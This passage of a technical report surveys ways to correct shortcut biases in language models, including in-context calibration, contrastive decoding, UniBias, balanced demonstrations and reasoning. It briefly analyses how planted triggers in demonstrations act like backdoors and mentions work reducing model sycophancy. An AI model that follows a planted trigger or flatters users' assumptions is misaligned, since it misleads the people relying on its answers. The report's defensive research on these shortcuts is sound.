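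In one example, GPT-J has to classify an article about a video game as world, sports, business or technology news. The correct answer is "technology", but the model answers "business" when the demonstrations mostly sound like business news and "sports" when they mostly sound like sports news, even though both prompts contain the same labels in the same order. Over a balanced set of test articles, GPT-J gave "business" an average probability of 34% with the first prompt and "sports" 30% with the second, compared with 25% for an even split.

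The correction, called in-context calibration, estimates this tilt from the K demonstrations in the prompt:

1. Take one demonstration out of the prompt and have the model label its text, with the other K − 1 still in place. Call the label probabilities Pᵢ(y).
2. Shuffle the words of that text and have the model label it again. Call these probabilities Rᵢ(y). They measure the pull of the individual words without their context.
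3. Repeat this for every demonstration and average the results, with a weight w on the intact texts.
4. Divide the label probabilities for each real input by this average, and choose the label with the highest result.

As a formula,

score(y | x) = p(y | demonstrations, x) / { (1/K) Σᵢ [ w × Pᵢ(y) + (1 − w) × Rᵢ(y) ] }

With eight demonstrations, the estimate takes 16 extra model runs per prompt and no data beyond the prompt itself.

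Jang and colleagues tested this on 27 datasets with w = 0.5. GPT-J's average macro-F1 rose from 0.48 to 0.60. When they replaced the label names with arbitrary numbers, so that the model could learn the mapping only from the demonstrations, macro-F1 rose from 0.40 to 0.49. Using "N/A" in place of the shuffled texts gave only 0.49 with ordinary labels and 0.38 with numbers. Llama 2 70B's F1 also improved, by 15% with ordinary labels and 9% with numbers. Shuffling made the correction slightly better for sentiment but slightly worse for NLI, where word order matters more.

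In-context calibration divides by the same numbers for every input that shares a prompt. It can correct the tilt toward business or sports, which is part of b(P), but it can't isolate the effect of a trigger. Suppose the model assigns "positive" a probability of 90% for demonstrations with the trigger and 30% for an equal number without it. The average is 60%, and the correction lowers the odds of "positive" by the same factor whether or not a review contains the trigger.

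### Could demonstrations supply the bias expert?

Removing a trigger's effect by division takes an estimate that depends on the input. The bias expert in *DBR*, which sees only the top shortcut words of each text, suggests one way to get it. The prompting equivalent would reduce the demonstrations and the test input to their suspected shortcut words, then run the same model on what is left. If P is the full prompt, P′ the reduced prompt and s the shortcut words in the input, the correction would be

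q(y | x) ∝ p(y | P, x) / p(y | P′, s)

Suppose a negative review contains the trigger, and the model gives "positive" a probability of 60% with the full prompt and 85% with the reduced one. Dividing the odds gives 1.5 / 5.67 ≈ 0.26, or a probability of about 21%, so the answer changes to "negative". Some of the ordinary label bias should cancel too, because both prompts contain the same labels in the same order.

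Nobody seems to have published a test of this. The main risk is that the shortcut may be stronger in one prompt than in the other. In the reduced prompt, the model has only the trigger to use, so it might rely on the trigger more than it does in a real review, which would make the correction too large. The correction could also be too small, since the content-free maths inputs used by Matton and colleagues seemed to underestimate the effect of the user's opinion.

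The closest tested method has a different aim. Peng, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Input-Label Mapping in In-Context Learning with Contrastive Decoding*, run each input under a normal prompt P and under a prompt P⁻ that keeps the labels but pairs each with a text that belongs to another label. They score each label by

p(y | P, x) × [ p(y | P, x) / p(y | P⁻, x) ]^α

with α = 1 in the main tests. The division is meant to strengthen whatever the model has learned from the correct pairing. Average accuracy on seven datasets rose by 1.6 to 3.1 points for six models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. In five of them, at least half of the gain came from a single dataset, which asks whether a sentence is subjective or objective.

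This method would probably increase the effect of a planted trigger, because it strengthens the mapping in the demonstrations, and the trigger is part of that mapping. If the trigger appears with "positive" in the normal prompt, the mismatched prompt pairs the triggered texts with "negative". Under that prompt, the model would tend to give a triggered input a lower probability of "positive", and dividing by a lower probability raises the score. With α = 1, the trigger would count about three times, twice through the squared probability from the normal prompt and once through the division.

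*Exploring Demonstration Ensembling for In-context Learning* (2023) applies a product of experts to prompts, without any division. It splits the demonstrations into groups, runs the model once with each group, raises each resulting label probability to a weight, and multiplies the results. This could dilute a shortcut that appears in only one group. With three equally weighted groups, the trigger's shift in that group would count for a third. But if every group has the trigger, the product would not remove its effect.

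### Balanced and counterfactual demonstrations

Product of experts is one of several common methods for reducing shortcuts during training. *Mitigating Shortcuts in Language Models with Soft Label Encoding* (2023) also compares its method with example reweighting, regularized confidence and debiasing masks, which switch off part of a network. Some of these methods have counterparts that don't change the stored weights.

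Reweighting gives more influence to training examples where the shortcut fails. *Not All Demonstration Examples are Equally Beneficial* (2023) weights the demonstrations in a prompt. A simpler option is to choose demonstrations in which the shortcut feature appears equally often with each label. Zhou, Xu and colleagues tried this with GPT-3.5 on reviews of shoes, films and restaurants in *Explore Spurious Correlations at the Concept Level in Language Models* (2023). In the biased prompts, all four demonstrations that mentioned a concept such as food had one sentiment, and the four that didn't had the other. In the balanced prompts, both sentiments occurred equally often with and without the concept.

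The bias measure compares a concept's effect on accuracy for positive reviews with its effect for negative ones, and zero means no bias. Its average size across the 12 concepts was 4.4 points with biased prompts and 3.6 with balanced ones. For style in shoe reviews, it was 12.6 points with the biased prompt and 11.6 with the balanced one. Balancing can stop a prompt from adding a shortcut, but these small differences suggest that GPT-3.5 learned most of the associations in training, not from the demonstrations.

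Random demonstrations worked better than counterexamples against a shortcut learned in fine-tuning. Schoch and Ji fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on 200 examples in which text length predicted the label, then gave it 16 demonstrations. Randomly chosen demonstrations counteracted the length bias, but ones that reversed the association between length and label gave the model a new bias in the other direction. This is an argument for balanced demonstrations over counterexamples alone.

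Counterfactual pairs are a stricter form of balance because they also keep the rest of the text nearly constant. Román Jaimes used rewritten pairs for training. In a prompt, one of these pairs would show the same negation word with two different labels. Nobody seems to have tested this on the negation shortcut, though *Retrieving Counterfactuals Improves Visual In-Context Learning* (2026) reports that counterfactual demonstrations help models that process images and text.

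The benefit is clearer in fine-tuning. When Zhou, Xu and colleagues had ChatGPT write examples of the missing combinations of concept and label, the average bias of DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, fell from 4.9 to 2.7 points. Removing examples until the data were balanced lowered it only to 3.4.

### Masking words and adding warnings

Song and colleagues compare masking shortcut words in a prompt to keyword regularization, which discourages a model from relying on particular words during training. They cite Zhou, Xu and colleagues as an example, but that study masked words in fine-tuning data, not prompts. Replacing the ten words most closely tied to each concept reduced DistilBERT's average bias only from 4.9 to about 4.4 points, and the bias grew for two of the eight concepts. Masking words can miss the concept itself, since a review can be about food without using any of the ten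 words.

Masking works better when the shortcut has a fixed form. In the maths task of Matton and colleagues, deleting the user's opinion ranked the solutions about as well as averaging over edited copies. A planted trigger should be just as easy to delete if someone has found it. To find possible shortcuts, *UNMASK* has a language model read batches of training texts without their labels and propose surface patterns, each with a small piece of code that checks whether a text has the pattern. A user could run these checks on a set of demonstrations and count how often each pattern occurs with each label.

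A prompt can also include a warning about the shortcut. *Spurious Correlations and Beyond* (2025) studied the extraction of patients' drug use from clinical notes, where models tended to infer drug use from a mention of alcohol or smoking. On notes that mentioned alcohol, an instruction not to assume drug use without evidence cut the error rate of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model from 66% to 41%. Increasing the number of demonstrations from three to as many as eight also helped, but less. The warning requires no labels or probabilities, but whoever writes it has to know the shortcut.

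### Switching off parts of the model

Zhou, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *UniBias*, look for the bias inside the model. They examine attention heads, which carry information from earlier words to later ones, and feed-forward vectors, which are fixed patterns that a layer adds to the model's internal state in varying amounts. For each component, they calculate how much it raises or lowers the logit of every label word. They then switch off the components that meet three conditions:

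- The component has a substantial effect on the label words.
- It favours some labels over others.
- Its effect is nearly the same for every input.

With one demonstration per label, the method raised Llama-2 7B's average accuracy on 12 datasets from 67.1% to 70.5%, compared with 68.5% for contextual calibration and 68.7% for domain-context calibration. One of the identified attention heads attended most to the last demonstration, even when the demonstrations were in reverse order, which helps to explain why models favour the label at the end of a prompt. Once the components have been chosen, inference takes no longer than before.

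The third condition restricts the method to label bias. A head that reacts to a trigger word pushes the prediction toward "positive" only when the word is present, so its effect varies between inputs and UniBias does not select it. Finding such a head would require comparing inputs with and without the trigger.

Song and colleagues describe pruning methods that score individual neurons to find shortcuts, then set the high-scoring ones to zero. They warn that one neuron often serves several purposes, so zeroing it may also remove useful knowledge. *Beyond Hidden-Layer Manipulation* (2025) reports that early attempts to remove bias by changing the hidden layers made the model's text collapse, while adjusting the final logits was stable. The UniBias tests only involved choosing labels, so they would not have revealed such a collapse.

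The remedies differ a good deal in what they require:

| Remedy | Labelled examples | Access to the model |
|---|---|---|
| In-context calibration | only the demonstrations | label probabilities |
| Division by a shortcut-only prompt (untested) | only the demonstrations | label probabilities |
| Balanced or counterfactual demonstrations | a labelled pool, or a model to write the examples | text only |
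| Masking or a warning | none | text only |
| UniBias | 20 per label, or about twice as many unlabelled texts | internal components |

All of these except in-context calibration and UniBias also require the user to know or guess the shortcut, unless random demonstrations happen to be balanced enough.

### When to change the prompt

Correcting the output makes most sense for a bias that affects every input under a prompt, such as a bias toward the last label or the general subject of the demonstrations. Any set of demonstrations has an order and a subject, so a user can't avoid them by choosing a different prompt. In-context calibration estimates this bias directly, without having to identify its source.

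When a feature lines up with the labels by accident, changing the demonstrations is simpler than estimating λ_P(s) for every input, and it also works with models that return no probabilities. Sometimes it's the only option, because the prompt doesn't show which task the user meant. Suppose the labels are "X" and "Y", every X demonstration is a positive review that mentions food, and every Y demonstration is a negative review that doesn't. The task could be to detect either sentiment or food. A model that answers "X" for a negative review of a meal isn't necessarily wrong, and adjusting its probabilities can't reveal which task was intended. Adding a negative review of a meal with the label "Y" rules out the possibility that X just means "mentions food".

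Balancing the demonstrations is much less effective against associations the model learned in pretraining, as the GPT-3.5 results show. Countering those associations needs a change to the test input, a warning, or a correction that varies with the shortcut.

Systems that retrieve new demonstrations for each input are harder to protect, because nobody reviews the prompts before they reach the model. In-context calibration would have to repeat its extra runs for every answer, and it would still miss an accidental trigger. An automatic check for features that correlate with the labels could reject or rebalance a bad set of demonstrations before the model runs, but it would catch only the features it was designed to look for.

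## Do these corrections work when the model reasons or writes a long answer?

Calibration assumes that the model picks from a short list of labels and the user can read each label's probability at one point in the output. This assumption fails when a model reasons in writing before it answers. The shortcut can shape the reasoning, and by the time the model writes a label, it gives that label nearly all the probability. Some decoding methods apply the same kind of division to every token instead. In a 2026 test, one of these methods made answers follow the written reasoning more closely, but it fixed none of the wrong answers that came from faulty reasoning.

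### Why correcting the final label comes too late

Yuan and colleagues give an example of a shortcut affecting a model's reasoning. They asked Gemini-Pro to decide step by step whether "The manager near the professor recommended the bankers" entails "The professor recommended the bankers." In its third step, the model incorrectly wrote that the two statements are syntactically identical, and it then answered "entailment". That answer is the natural conclusion from the third step, so the label's probability mostly measures how well the answer fits the model's earlier text.

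If r is the written reasoning, the probability of a label y for an input x is

p(y | x) = Σᵣ p(r | x) × p(y | x, r)

where the sum runs over everything the model might write. A shortcut can act through p(r | x), by making some lines of reasoning more likely than others. But the label probability at the end of one run is only p(y | x, r) for that run. Suppose it is 99.9% for entailment, and a bias expert gives entailment 90%. Dividing the odds of 999 by 9 leaves 111, which is still a probability of 99.1%. When the model's probability was 70%, the same division brought it down to 21%.

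*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) notes that reasoning models can give their final answers probabilities very close to 1. On two datasets, the researchers therefore stopped the reasoning 95% of the way through, had the model answer, and measured the probabilities at that point. In *Entropy trajectory shape predicts LLM reasoning reliability* (2026), confidence scores based on token probabilities stayed above 0.8 whether or not the answer was right. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) suggests that confidence will be poorly calibrated when models reason, because on a hard maths problem a model usually can't predict its answer until it has finished reasoning.

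Reasoning may also remove some of the label bias that calibration was meant to correct. *Wrong Prediction, Right Answer* (2026) found that predictions can collapse onto a single label when a model has to compress a multi-step deduction into one token. The paper speculates that the collapse should shrink when the model can write out its answer.

### The same arithmetic at every token

A long answer has no short list of labels, but it is a series of choices between possible next tokens, and each choice has probabilities that one can adjust. For a token t, the general formula is

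q(t) ∝ p(t) × [ p₊(t) / p₋(t) ]^α

Here p is the model's own probability, given the prompt and the text so far, p₊ comes from a model or prompt with a wanted property, and p₋ comes from one with an unwanted property. α sets the strength of the correction. Dividing by p₋ is the quotient form again, with p₋ as the bias expert.

*DExperts* (Liu, Sap and colleagues, 2021) steers GPT-2 with two small models, one fine-tuned on non-toxic comments (p₊) and the other on toxic ones (p₋). This reduced the chance of getting at least one toxic text in 25 attempts from 52% to 13%. The large model's weights don't change, but the small models must be trained. About 650 comments were enough to match the best earlier method.

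Context-aware decoding, from *Trusting Your Evidence* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2023), needs no training. It runs the same model with and without a passage or instruction. The probabilities with that text serve as both p and p₊, and those without it as p₋. *Contrastive Decoding* (Li, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) instead divides a large model's probabilities by those of a small model from the same family, without the extra factor p, because small models are more prone to repetition and drifting off topic.

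One of Shi and colleagues' tests asks for a quote that ends in the word "early" and begins "Better late than". Models tend to write "never". Suppose these are the only two candidates, and the model gives "never" 60% and "early" 40%. Without the instruction, it gives them 95% and 5%. With α = 1, the scores are

- "never": 0.60 × 0.60 / 0.95 ≈ 0.38
- "early": 0.40 × 0.40 / 0.05 = 3.20

After rescaling, "early" has a probability of about 89%. The method then adds the chosen token to the text that follows each prompt and repeats the calculation for the next token.

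Dividing the large model's token probabilities by the small model's can favor nonsense. In an example from Li and colleagues, the large model gave the token "NetMessage" a probability of three in a billion, but the small model's was about 37,500 times lower, so this token had the highest ratio. They therefore consider only tokens that the large model gives at least a tenth of its top token's probability. This also helps with easy choices, such as the second half of "unicorn", where both models are almost certain of the correct token, so its ratio is close to 1 and an unlikely token could otherwise beat it.

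Under this rule, the correction has no effect once the top token has more than about 91% of the probability, because no other token can reach a tenth of that. A shortcut that makes the model this confident would not be corrected.

*DExperts* studied toxicity and sentiment, *Contrastive Decoding* studied fluency and coherence, and *Trusting Your Evidence* studied faithfulness to the prompt. None of the three tested a shortcut in the sense of a misleading cue for a label. The quote test comes closest, because the familiar ending resembles what Song and colleagues call an instinctive shortcut. On that test, context-aware decoding raised LLaMA-30B's accuracy from 25.8% to 50.6%.

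### Results from 2026 on passages and quotes

Lee, Park and Lim (2026), in *Two Views, Two Strengths*, tested context-aware decoding on six newer models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. It raised the average score by 7.8 points on passages altered to contradict what the models had memorized, but lowered it by 2.1 points on ordinary passages. One question was who plays Zooey in a film, and the passage included "Rashida Jones as Zooey Rice". Llama 3.1 8B answered correctly without the correction but answered "Zooey Rice" with it. The correction favoured "Zooey Rice" because only the passage supplied that name. It penalizes answers the model has already memorized, even correct ones like the actress's name, because the passage hardly raises their probability.

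Lee and colleagues trace part of the problem to the comparison prompt, because removing the passage also changes the instruction that refers to it. They compare the full prompt with two others. One keeps the passage but tells the model to ignore it, and the other keeps the instruction but uses a passage from a different question. With a separate strength for each comparison, scores rose by 7.2 points on altered passages and 0.8 points on ordinary ones. In the quote test, replacing the requested ending with one from another example raised accuracy from 66.0% to 72.0%, while deleting the instruction raised it only to 69.1%. As with content-free inputs, replacing text with a realistic substitute works better than deleting it. The method takes about three times as long as ordinary sampling. The experiments covered only short answers, with the Qwen3 models' reasoning mode switched off.

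Bendre, Gupta and colleagues (2026) are more sceptical about the correction in models that describe images. In *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs*, they found that it raised the scores of objects missing from the picture as often as it lowered them. Most of the improvement in captions came from the rule that discards unlikely tokens, which makes sampling more like always taking the top token. Replacing the correction with random noise worked at least as well. This explanation doesn't seem to fit the results on passages. Lee and colleagues tried a lower temperature, which also concentrates sampling on the most likely tokens, but it gained only 0.2 points, compared with 4.0 for their method. Still, the image results show that a better score alone is weak evidence that the division removed what it was supposed to remove.

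### A test on shortcuts in reasoning

*Mitigating Query Shortcuts in Chain-of-Thought with Context-Aware Decoding* (Yamaguchi, 2026) comes closest to this report's question. It addresses a shortcut in which the model answers straight from the question and ignores its written reasoning. The model first writes its reasoning in the usual way. For the answer, p and p₊ are both the probability given the question and the reasoning, p₋ is the probability given the question alone, and α = 1.

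Yamaguchi also tried adding the two sets of logits, which multiplies the probabilities. These are the results for Qwen3-8B, where GSM8K and MATH are sets of maths problems:

| Accuracy (%) | Ordinary decoding | Logits added | Context-aware decoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, model's own reasoning | 89.2 | 81.3 | 89.9 |
| GSM8K, correct reasoning supplied | 94.9 | 83.4 | 95.8 |
| GSM8K, reasoning from another problem | 43.4 | 50.8 | 27.8 |
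| MATH | 17.2 | 15.6 | 27.6 |
| CommonsenseQA | 78.3 | 77.2 | 80.1 |
| MMLU-Pro | 50.2 | 48.6 | 52.3 |

Adding the logits is a product of experts, and it made the model worse at every task where the reasoning was the model's own or was correct. This fits the earlier algebra, since multiplying at test time counts the shortcut twice and removing it requires division.

The drop from 43.4% to 27.8% shows that answers depended more on the supplied reasoning. It is less clear that this is an improvement, because a model that ignores reasoning from an unrelated problem and answers correctly is behaving sensibly.

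The ten-point gain on MATH also needs some caution. *TTCL* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reports that Qwen3-8B, without further training, scores 84.4% on MATH500, a selection of problems from the same dataset. The 17.2% baseline is therefore probably low for reasons other than ability, such as reasoning that was cut short or answers in the wrong format, and some of the gain may come from fixing those problems.

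Annotators judged Qwen3-8B's reasoning on all 1,319 GSM8K test problems. The reasoning was correct in 1,201 cases, but the model still gave 33 wrong answers, and context-aware decoding fixed 10 of them. In the other 118 cases, faulty reasoning led to 110 wrong answers, and context-aware decoding fixed none. The correction helps when the model reasons correctly but answers wrongly, though most of the wrong answers came from faulty reasoning.

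One could instead apply a correction throughout the reasoning, with p₋ from a prompt that contains little besides the shortcut. In the example about the professor, that prompt might shuffle the premise's words, which keeps the overlap but loses the meaning. The correction would have to act early, because both prompts share the text written so far. Once the model has written that the two statements are identical, both prompts would lead to "entailment", and the ratio would be close to 1. Nobody seems to have published a test of this.

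Context-aware decoding would strengthen a shortcut that the user added, such as an opinion, so the correction has to weaken the influence of that text instead. *Beyond Hidden-Layer Manipulation* runs the model with and without a biasing text and subtracts γ times the difference in logits from the logits with the text. Setting γ = 1 gives the logits without the text, and γ = ½ gives the average of the two sets, which is the product of experts over edited copies from the discussion of reversed shortcuts.

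### Does reasoning reduce shortcuts by itself?

Yuan and colleagues concluded in 2024 that step-by-step prompting notably reduces reliance on shortcuts. Their test collection, Shortcut Suite, covers six shortcuts in NLI. In two of the sets, the hypothesis is either a complete clause of the premise or an unbroken stretch of its words, and half of the hypotheses don't follow. The results depend a good deal on the model and the shortcut:

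| Accuracy (%) | Direct: entailed | Direct: not entailed | Step by step: entailed | Step by step: not entailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, clauses | 96.7 | 80.0 | 96.0 | 94.0 |
| GPT-4, stretches of words | 95.8 | 73.5 | 98.0 | 61.3 |
| LLaMA2-Chat-13B, clauses | 95.9 | 0.8 | 53.9 | 41.7 |

GPT-4 clearly improved on clauses but got worse on stretches of words. Yuan and colleagues cite LLaMA2-Chat-13B's rise from 0.8% to 41.7% on non-entailed pairs as an improvement, but the model's accuracy on entailed pairs fell by about as much. Its average accuracy over both labels went from 48.4% to 47.8%, so it answered "entailment" less often without getting better at telling the pairs apart. On items with an irrelevant negation attached, GPT-4's accuracy rose only from 54.3% to 58.3%.

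Later work on models trained to reason suggests that more reasoning doesn't reliably reduce shortcuts. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) tested models on predicting students' grades from facts about their lives. Without demonstrations, some models sensibly relied mainly on study hours when they reasoned briefly. When they reasoned longer, they gave more weight to sleep and stress, and their predictions got worse. Longer reasoning gives a model more chances to find a plausible but irrelevant feature.

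Training data also affect whether reasoning helps. *From Shortcuts to Reasoning* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a 7-billion-parameter model on questions about what characters in a story believe, using a dataset that contained shortcuts. The model scored 94.3% when it reasoned first and 96.1% when it didn't, but only about 35% either way on a different dataset. On data without shortcuts, training with reasoning was consistently best. After training on the data with shortcuts, the model also wrote worse reasoning than the untrained model did when given a simple step-by-step prompt.

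Some models reason in internal vectors instead of words. *Do Latent Tokens Think?* (2025) trained one such model, COCONUT, on questions with planted shortcuts. Its accuracy was close to 100% when the shortcut pointed to the right answer, 13% on the original test set, and almost zero when the shortcut pointed to a wrong answer. When the training data had no shortcuts, accuracy was slightly above 60% in every case. Errors caused by the shortcut rose sharply when training moved from written to internal reasoning. Decoding corrections would do little for such a model because its intermediate steps have no token probabilities to adjust.

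### The case for still changing the weights

If a model has learned to reason badly, the remedy may have to be training. Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Reasoning in Language Models*, published a method for this in March 2026. It needs a small validation set in which the shortcut doesn't determine the answer. During training, it looks for two signs that an example teaches a shortcut:

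- The example's gradient points in a different direction from the gradient on the validation set.
- Most of the gradient comes from the tokens of the final answer, and little from the reasoning.

The method gives less weight to examples with these signs and removes part of their gradient before it updates the model. Unlike a product of experts, it doesn't need a model of the shortcut, but it does need clean data.

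One task was to decide whether two numbers add up to at least 10. In 70% of the training examples, the label depended only on whether the first number was at least 5. Cao and colleagues measured accuracy and also robustness, which is accuracy on items where the shortcut gives the wrong answer. The averages over three tasks were:

| Method | Accuracy (%) | Robustness (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 68.8 | 19.4 |
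| Majority vote over five sampled answers | 69.1 | 23.3 |
| Removing harmful examples (influence filtering) | 76.0 | 47.7 |
| The new method | 92.5 | 87.9 |

Influence filtering had the highest accuracy of the eleven comparison methods, none of which was a product of experts or a calibration method. The closest to either was Learning from Failure, which uses a biased classifier to train a debiased one. It did no better on robustness than ordinary training.

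The gains are large, but they come from three synthetic tasks and a model with 3.2 million parameters, about a thousandth the size of a small modern language model. Cao and colleagues also list only 87.6% accuracy and 74.2% robustness in their search over settings for the ones they say they chose, and they don't explain the difference from the main result. The results are a good reason to try the method on a real reasoning model, though its two signs might be harder to read there.

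### What works without token probabilities

In 2021, OpenAI's interface returned the log-probabilities of the 100 most likely tokens at each step. That was enough for Liu and colleagues to steer a version of GPT-3, reducing its chance of producing a toxic text in 25 attempts from 52% to 11%. Access is less consistent now. Some providers, including OpenAI for its GPT-5 series, return no log-probabilities, but *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* includes option probabilities from Gemini 3 Flash. Decoding corrections require even more access, because they need the probabilities under every prompt at every step and control over which token comes next.

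A user can run the model many times and use the frequency of each answer in place of its label probability, as Zheng and colleagues did with GPT-3.5 for PriDe. This has a further advantage for a reasoning model, because the frequencies estimate p(y | x), the sum over all possible reasoning, whereas the probability of the final token reflects only one run. In *Entropy trajectory shape predicts LLM reasoning reliability*, the share of five samples that agreed on an answer varied between 0.14 and 0.75, so it did not saturate. But early in the reasoning, it was barely better than chance at predicting whether the final answer would be right, with an AUROC of 0.547.

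Repeating a run and taking the majority answer doesn't by itself remove a shortcut, as Cao and colleagues' table shows. If the shortcut acts in every run, the runs all give the same wrong answer. *TTCL* has the same risk because it trains a model's stated confidence to match how often the model gives each answer. Zhang, Peng and colleagues warn that such training can lead every run to give the same incorrect answer with a confidence near 100%, and they slow down the updates to prevent this.

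The input has to change between runs. Matton and colleagues tested averaging label probabilities over edited copies of the input, and the same method should work with answer frequencies. Suppose a reasoning model answers "paralegal" in 18 of 20 runs when a biography describes a woman and in 3 of 20 when the same biography describes a man. The average is 52.5%, and it includes the shortcut's effect on the reasoning because each run starts from an edited text. The same approach works for the order of options in a multiple-choice question if votes are counted by each option's text rather than its letter.

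Getting one answer this way takes 40 runs, each with its own reasoning. Even then, the standard error is about 5 percentage points, so 52.5% is no real evidence for either occupation. Averaging frequencies is also safer than dividing them or averaging their logarithms, because an answer that never comes up in 20 runs has a frequency of zero, and you can't divide by zero or take its logarithm.

The model can also consider the alternatives within a single run, which takes less compute. *SWAYed by False Premises* (2026) uses a prompt with ten worked examples to reduce sycophancy. Each example reasons through what the user's assumption suggests, then what the answer would be under the opposite assumption, and finally an answer that ignores the user's view. This significantly reduced sycophancy on a set of debate questions and requires only text. But the user's assumption is still in the input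 while the model reasons, so the prompt can't guarantee the same answer for two inputs that differ only in the shortcut, as averaging over edited copies can.
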